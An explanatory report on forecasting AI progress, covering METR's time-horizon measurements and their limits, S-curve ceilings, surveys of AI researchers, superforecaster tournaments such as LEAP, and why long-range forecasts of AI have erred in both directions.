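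In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that a software-only explosion would happen within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it more likely than not. Erdil thought the evidence did not justify much confidence in a loop that multiplies progress many times over on a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expected AI research to be fully automated soon, probably in 2027, and thought that current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn, would then disappear quickly.

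Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, still thinks AI is as likely as not to be able to fully automate people's work by 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 would justify preparing for one.

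## Extending measured trends into the future

The simplest way to forecast AI is to measure how fast it has been improving and assume the pace will continue. This only works if the measured quantity tracks something people care about. In AI, the most predictable quantity is the loss, and few people care about it for its own sake.

### From loss to ability

The scaling formula fits the loss so well that developers can train a few small models and predict the loss of a much larger one. But people can infer little from the predicted loss about how well the larger model will do a particular task, such as helping with a tax return.

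The loss is an average over every word in a huge body of text, and an ability may affect very few of those words. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 10%. Its loss on those words is 2.3. If the model learns to do arithmetic perfectly, its loss on them falls to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

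Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, which they called emergent, seemed to be missing from smaller models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. Adding three-digit numbers was one example. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness often came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a 20-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 90% per digit this rises to 12%, at 95% to 36% and at 99% to 82%. Someone who had counted correct digits would have seen steady progress.

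This explains some of the jumps, but it doesn't make the forecast reliable. Someone who needs the sum can't use an answer with only 15 correct digits, and for many tasks nobody knows of a similar way to measure partial progress. Lourie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed results from two earlier projects and found that in most cases, task performance did not follow a predictable scaling law. Some scores jumped, some rose and then fell, and some showed no trend. Measuring the loss on different text could also change the pattern. The researchers say better methods might overcome these problems, but for now forecasters who want to predict abilities have to measure them directly.

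### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because each one covers a narrow range of difficulty. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody could forecast how the AIs of 2027 would score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests did not exist yet. METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon. It has since become central to AI forecasting, and the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

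METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, the longest of which takes a person about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

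An AI then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. α is higher for a more capable AI, and β is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which makes the left side zero, so log₂ t = α/β. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same AI would complete 29% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

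METR repeats this for a series of models and plots the horizons against release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line. METR does not use the dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not guarantee this pattern.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being even for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

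An AI's horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

### The November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

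The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR chose tasks like these because they bear on whether AI could take over AI research, which requires deciding what is worth measuring.

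METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That may be fast progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters are therefore extending a trend for checkable tasks, and they have to guess how far AI will lag on the rest.

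### Small differences in pace

Compounding makes long forecasts extremely sensitive to the doubling time. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows about 380-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100,000-fold. Starting from a 40-hour work week, the horizon would reach tasks that take a person nearly 8 years at the slower pace and about 2,000 years at the faster one, though it is hard to say what a 2,000-year task would be.

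Both rates come from METR's data. The original estimate was a doubling time of seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives different rates depending on where the trend starts. The last column below shows what a five-hour horizon, about the longest on record at the time, would become after a year at each rate.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
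|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days with METR's new set of tasks and 165 days with its previous set of 170. METR thinks the new set is better, but admits that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and is now measuring something slightly different.

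The assumed pace of doubling affects forecasts of dates much less than forecasts of levels. Getting from a working week to a working year takes between five and six doublings, which is 3.3 years at the slow pace and 1.7 years at the fast one. That is a twofold difference, compared with a 270-fold difference in the forecast level.

Errors in the starting point matter even less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large moves a forecast date by only about four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated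 how long those tasks take, and the true doubling time would differ from the measured one.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went a little higher in case the faster recent pace turned out to be real.

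By 5 March this forecast looked much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for the previous record holder, which had come out two and a half months earlier. Given the recent pace, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

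If a working week means 40 hours, the November figure is at the upper end of what Cotra expected in January and well short of what she expected in March. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed the tasks by then and the year was not over. Still, someone who had updated on every new data point could have overshot. Cotra had also overestimated progress in 2025 on nearly all the benchmarks she made predictions about.

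### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

No exponential trend in the real world lasts forever, so the horizon will presumably level off somewhere. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. It begins as an exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

horizon = E/(1 + E/L)

E is what the horizon would be if the exponential continued, and L is the ceiling. When E is small compared with L, the denominator is close to 1, so the logistic curve almost matches the exponential. The table compares an exponential that is at 12 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months with three logistic curves that follow it at first but have different ceilings.

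| | Ceiling of 120 hours | Ceiling of 1,200 hours | Ceiling of 12,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 12 |
| In one year | 60 | 110 | 120 | 121 |
| In three years | 119 | 1,093 | 6,071 | 12,288 |

With the lowest ceiling, AI's horizon is already about a tenth of the way to that ceiling but only 9% below the pure exponential. METR could not have detected a difference of that size, because its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains every figure in the first row. A year later the horizon would be 50% below the exponential, which might be detectable, but only one more doubling would remain before the ceiling.

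*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) splits the AI progress in METR's data into two parts, the ability of base models and the ability that comes from training them to reason, and fits an S-curve to each. On this analysis, base models passed their inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning would reach its inflection point soon, and AI's capabilities would then level off.

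METR had explained that it does not fit such curves because it had seen no sign of the exponential slowing down, and because "small differences in the underlying data" can "yield wildly different asymptotes" when all the data come from the left side of an S-curve. In the table above, for example, a change of about 1 hour in today's figure separates a ceiling of three working weeks from one of six working years. METR's objection seems right to me as a criticism of any particular predicted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling, because the data would look much the same if there were one.

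By November the plateau had not appeared. The February forecast is too vague about timing to count as refuted, but the split between base models and reasoning suggests why such forecasts tend to fail. If the paper is correct, one source of progress was already slowing in late 2024, and the overall trend continued because another took over. A series of S-curves can add up to something very close to an exponential as long as people keep finding new methods, but the data don't show whether they will find the next one.

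To extend a trend, a forecaster needs some idea of what is driving it. AI progress sped up in 2024, at about the time developers began to expand reinforcement learning. If that expansion caused the speed-up, progress should slow once reinforcement learning's share of the available compute cannot grow much further. If AI's help with research is now the main cause, progress could speed up instead. Both explanations fit past progress about equally well.

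### When the tests run out

Opus 4.6's interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. A task that a model nearly always completes gives almost no information about its limit, so the estimate depends on tasks near the horizon. According to Cotra, the set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

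Having an AI attempt the same tasks more times adds little information, because a sixth attempt mostly repeats what the first five showed. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the time, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent.

Human completion times were also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed new ones. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". A month later, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements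 above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding harder tasks is slow. To time a week-long task properly, METR has to hire several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail to complete it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, doubling the length of the longest tasks lets METR keep measuring progress for less than four more months.

Saturation can also make progress appear to plateau. Scores on an ordinary test cannot rise above 100%, so they trace an S-curve even if the models improve at a constant pace. And because people write the questions and the answer key, the top score is often close to what a careful expert can achieve. A chart of such scores would therefore show AI rising quickly to about human level and then flattening, as the convergence claim predicts, wherever AI's real limit was. Time horizons avoid a fixed maximum only as long as someone keeps supplying longer tasks.

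### What an extra hour measures

Even a perfectly measured horizon might not rise in step with ability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on 26 AIs and METR's 228 tasks by letting the data determine how difficulty depends on that time.

They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. The AIs most affected have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and many are from the period after GPT-4. Some of their horizons shift outside METR's original confidence intervals.

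Even so, Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they are not challenging the exponential growth. They also calculated a direct measure of each AI's ability, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling it matched METR's estimates almost perfectly. This suggests that METR had been measuring general software ability quite well, and that the uncertainty lies in translating that ability into human time.

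The translation between task length and difficulty matters more for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the same relationship should hold for tasks much longer than a day. If difficulty rises steeply beyond some length, the horizon could stall while AI continues to improve. If difficulty levels off, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon sharply.

Cotra's reason for taking the second possibility seriously is that long projects are often easier to divide than short tasks. Five people can't usefully split the work of debugging a single error, because each step depends on the one before, but people often finish a month-long software project faster by splitting it up. Perhaps most year-long projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In that case, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some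 agents managing others.

Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into smaller tasks would work completely, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it could work for a surprising number of projects, because AI agents can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience for. A colleague of Cotra's suggests measuring how long a task takes a whole team instead of one person. A proof that takes a mathematician a year of thought would still count as long, while a big but routine software project might not.

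### Test tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In other kinds of work, the time a task takes people may also be a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found this when it looked at a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and METR found the same for tasks about understanding videos.

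In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the famous forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside the two companies, and he thinks the gap is large enough to make the forecasts useless. An extrapolation in the style of METR's chart puts the best AI's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of roughly 9 minutes. When Naam compares figures for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

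A high success rate is hard to reach in real work, though, because some requests are impossible. Suppose 15% of the jobs that employees give an AI have missing files or contradictory instructions, so that nobody could do them. The AI must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% of the jobs are impossible, it can't reach 80%, however capable it is. Naam responds to this objection and two others, one of which is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison.

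Naam's argument matters more for forecasts if the gap is growing. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, the forecasts would be about five doublings too early, or a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. These data cover only four months at one company. If the slower growth continued, the delay would keep getting longer, and a forecaster relying on METR's chart would overestimate the pace of progress as well as the present level.

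Other evidence also points to a gap in level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Models the public has not seen

Public trends may also lag behind the technology. METR adds a model to its chart only after the developer has released it. Testing a model usually takes at least a week or two, and METR has time to test only some of them. When it last updated the old version of the chart, it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Developers may also have been using stronger models internally for months.

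If the best internal model were six months ahead of the best public one, its horizon would be about three times as long at the current pace. A constant delay would barely affect a forecast, because it would shift the whole line without changing its slope. But if developers began to withhold their best models for longer, perhaps for safety reasons, the public chart would flatten even though AI was improving as fast as before. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from a real plateau. They also cannot check much of the evidence from METR's October assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted it.

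## Expert surveys and forecasting contests

A forecaster can also ask experts instead of extending a trend. For more than sixty years, people have been predicting when machines will match humans, and many of the early predictions were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

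In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which it was made. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts and as people whose predictions had already failed. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern called Platt's law, that AI is always about thirty years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that nobody asks which current research will get us there, and the forecaster will probably have retired before the prediction can be tested.

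Some predictions relied on grand theories of history. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that modern forecasts of AGI also depend more on beliefs about how technology develops than on technical facts. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but expects a new one to take over every time, so he predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. An engineer who knows exactly how today's models work may be no better than a historian at judging whether new technologies will keep taking over in this way.

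### How the researcher surveys work

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking mostly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

Each respondent matched three probabilities with three years, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. This date can hide a lot of disagreement. If three experts put the chance that AI will have arrived by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%, the average is 50%.

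In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that they could by 2047. In the 2022 survey the 50% date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year since the 2016 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains the change.

The median researcher also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years after that point, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty. So the typical respondent did not expect a hard ceiling, but gave a 40% chance that AI would still not be vastly better after thirty years, which would be something like a soft ceiling.

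### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in several ways and got very different dates.

| Question | Date |
|---|---|
| Every task: name the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 2040 |
| Every task: give the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 2057 |
| Every task: both versions combined | 2047 |
| Own field: estimate progress so far, which the researchers then extended at a steady pace | 2042 |
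| Every occupation | 2116 |

Respondents should produce the same curve whether they name years for given probabilities or probabilities for given years, but the two methods give dates 17 years apart. Perhaps people take the years in the question as a hint, so a question about the next fifty years makes fifty years seem a reasonable answer. Sarma and colleagues say that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

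The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is harder to explain. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

However, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about surgery may find it harder to imagine a machine that can do everything. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may also have associated occupations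 with physical work, or given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when automation would be feasible.

Alexander thinks many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. Some had spent their careers on narrow problems, such as getting robot arms to assemble cars, and may never have considered the question. Small changes in wording can sway people in that position.

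We should therefore not take any single date from these surveys very seriously. Changes between surveys are more informative, because a constant bias cancels out when the questions are identical. From 2022 to 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, so researchers came to expect faster progress.

The experts also disagreed widely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines their answers about tasks and occupations, and finds that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

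### How accurate the surveys were

The surveys also asked about specific milestones, some of which AI has since reached. Alexander scored the 2016 survey in 2023 and found that the experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

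The 2022 survey did much worse. AI reached nine of its 32 milestones before the predicted date and none after it. AI had already reached three of the nine when the respondents answered. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and achieved five more, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. AI reached the last of the nine, writing a high school history essay, in 2023, two years before the predicted date.

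The score of nine to none overstates how badly the experts did, because only months had passed since the survey and milestones that AI would reach later than they predicted could not yet be counted. A fairer test uses the dates by which the experts gave AI a 10% chance of reaching each milestone. If those chances had been accurate, AI would have beaten the date on about three of the 32 milestones, but it did so on eight. That is still a poor result, although ChatGPT alone accounts for much of it.

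Alexander suggests that people were giving a waiting time that sounded reasonable instead of predicting a date. Suppose they always say that a moderately hard problem will take six years. If AI solves it in 2023, the 2016 answers are off by one year and the 2022 answers by five, though neither group knew anything about the date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later. That is halfway between no change, as with a fixed prediction, and the six-year shift expected under Platt's law.

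### Forecasting tournaments

Organizers of forecasting tournaments choose at least some participants for their forecasting records, and they score the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with nearly 90 superforecasters and about 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade each other.

The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result counts in the experts' favour because they had given it nearly four times as much probability. However, one surprise does not prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times.

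The institute now runs a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040.

Researchers were even more cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The 2023 survey had put it slightly earlier, at about 2050. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months after the 2024 survey.

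Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. The median forecast from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so an announcement alone cannot settle it.

### FrontierMath

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, also turned out much too low. In 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

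Part of the mistake was about the shape of the curve. Todd had not fully appreciated that when a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to track the odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

odds = p/(1 − p)

A score of 2% means odds of about 0.02, and a score of 40% means odds of 0.67, so the odds grew about 33-fold in 2025. At that pace, they would grow another 14-fold in nine more months and reach 9.2, a score of 90%. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would give only 69%. The odds-based estimate is close to the actual 94%, but it is easy to choose a good formula after seeing the answer, and Todd did not have the end-of-2025 score when making the forecast.

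Todd's other forecasts varied in accuracy. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before then. Todd's prediction that METR's 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. Todd may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue, but correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

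### A survey that got the scores nearly right

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Before the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
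| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

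OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so forecasters who knew about it didn't have to extrapolate as far. The forecasts were still impressively close on most of the tests, but were worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Forecasters expected revenue to roughly triple, but it grew more than sixfold from the survey's outdated starting figure. They also expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

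AI Digest recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the survey by Grace and colleagues, which used the same definition, produced a forecast of 2047. A forecast therefore depends heavily on who answers, and people who read a newsletter about AI progress are more likely than most to expect a lot of it.

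Epoch compared how well people predicted AI test scores and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hardest parts of a job. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark scores very well without knowing which of these views is right.

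### What the LEAP panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a much higher standard than matching the median human.

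The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. They also gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065, again assuming it arrives this century, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

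Asking experts to predict what their panel will agree on makes it possible to score a vague question, but the results can be misread. Experts had earlier predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yet someone certain that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario would give almost no chance that most of the panel would. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

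AI was already catching up with some of the panel's short-term forecasts while the survey was open. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

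### Why forecasting skill may not carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about world events that would have an answer within about a year, so they could see the results and adjust their methods. They can't yet do this with forecasts about AGI in 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

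Habits that work in the short term may even do harm later. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that "predict no change" is usually a good rule until something changes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that it doesn't happen for 20 years, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better record than one who always gave the correct 2%. Choosing forecasters by their past scores could therefore select people who underestimate large changes. We would expect this to produce mistakes like the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad, though we can't tell how much it contributed to that one.

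Forecasters also like to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. AGI has never happened, so any base rate involves an arbitrary choice. One simple method, Laplace's rule, gives the chance that something that has not happened in n years will happen in the next m:

chance = m/(n + m + 1)

If we start counting in 1956, when AI research became a field, the chance of AGI in the 20 years from 2026 is 20/91, or 22%. If we start in 2012, when deep learning took off, it is 20/35, or 57%. The method does not specify which start date is right, and neither figure depends on what AI can do now.

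There is little evidence about long-range forecasting in general. According to Sempere, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

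A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues was somewhat more encouraging. It examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead, about things that change slowly, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Sempere reports a Brier score of 0.07 for the 25-year forecasts, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. If 8% of the events happened, a person who said 8% every time would also score about 0.07 (0.08 × 0.92). The findings also may not apply to AI, which has not been changing slowly.

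Forecasting AI may also be harder than forecasting other things over the same period. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule by an average of 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on AI questions. But the AI questions in this set may have been harder, and 56 is a small sample.

### Too early, then too late

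Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, which makes them hard to correct. Simon expected human-level AI far too soon, while the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected AI's mathematical breakthroughs far too late. Someone in 1975 who had learned from past errors would have moved every date later, which would have been right for decades. The same correction in 2024 would have made the forecasts for mathematics even worse. People who now move every date earlier because of recent errors could make the opposite mistake.

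The direction of recent changes in forecasts suggests that forecasters have been slow to react. A good forecaster's changes of mind should be hard to predict, because someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and already knows they will say 40% next year should say 40% now. Yet surveys, prediction markets and computed timelines have all moved earlier over the past five years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

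Individual forecasters have not changed their estimates so steadily. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* reports that in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project all moved their AGI dates later. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. They may have been overreacting to each new result, or the evidence itself may have pointed in different directions.

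The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI also depends on who chose the questions. Only five of the forecasts that Todd made and later reviewed were formal. Three of the results fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two were much higher than expected. If these were 80% ranges, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The two misses were also not independent, because the same faster trend after 2024 raised scores in both mathematics and programming.

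Benchmarks are popular in these contests because they produce a clear number by a fixed date. As a result, there are far more forecasts about easily checked tasks, where AI has improved fastest, than about whether AI will run a business well or choose a good research question. LEAP's organisers choose their questions in advance and publish the full list, so someone could run a fairer test by scoring every forecast on it as the answers come in, including those nobody thinks to write about.

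## Timeline models and the human decisions they assume

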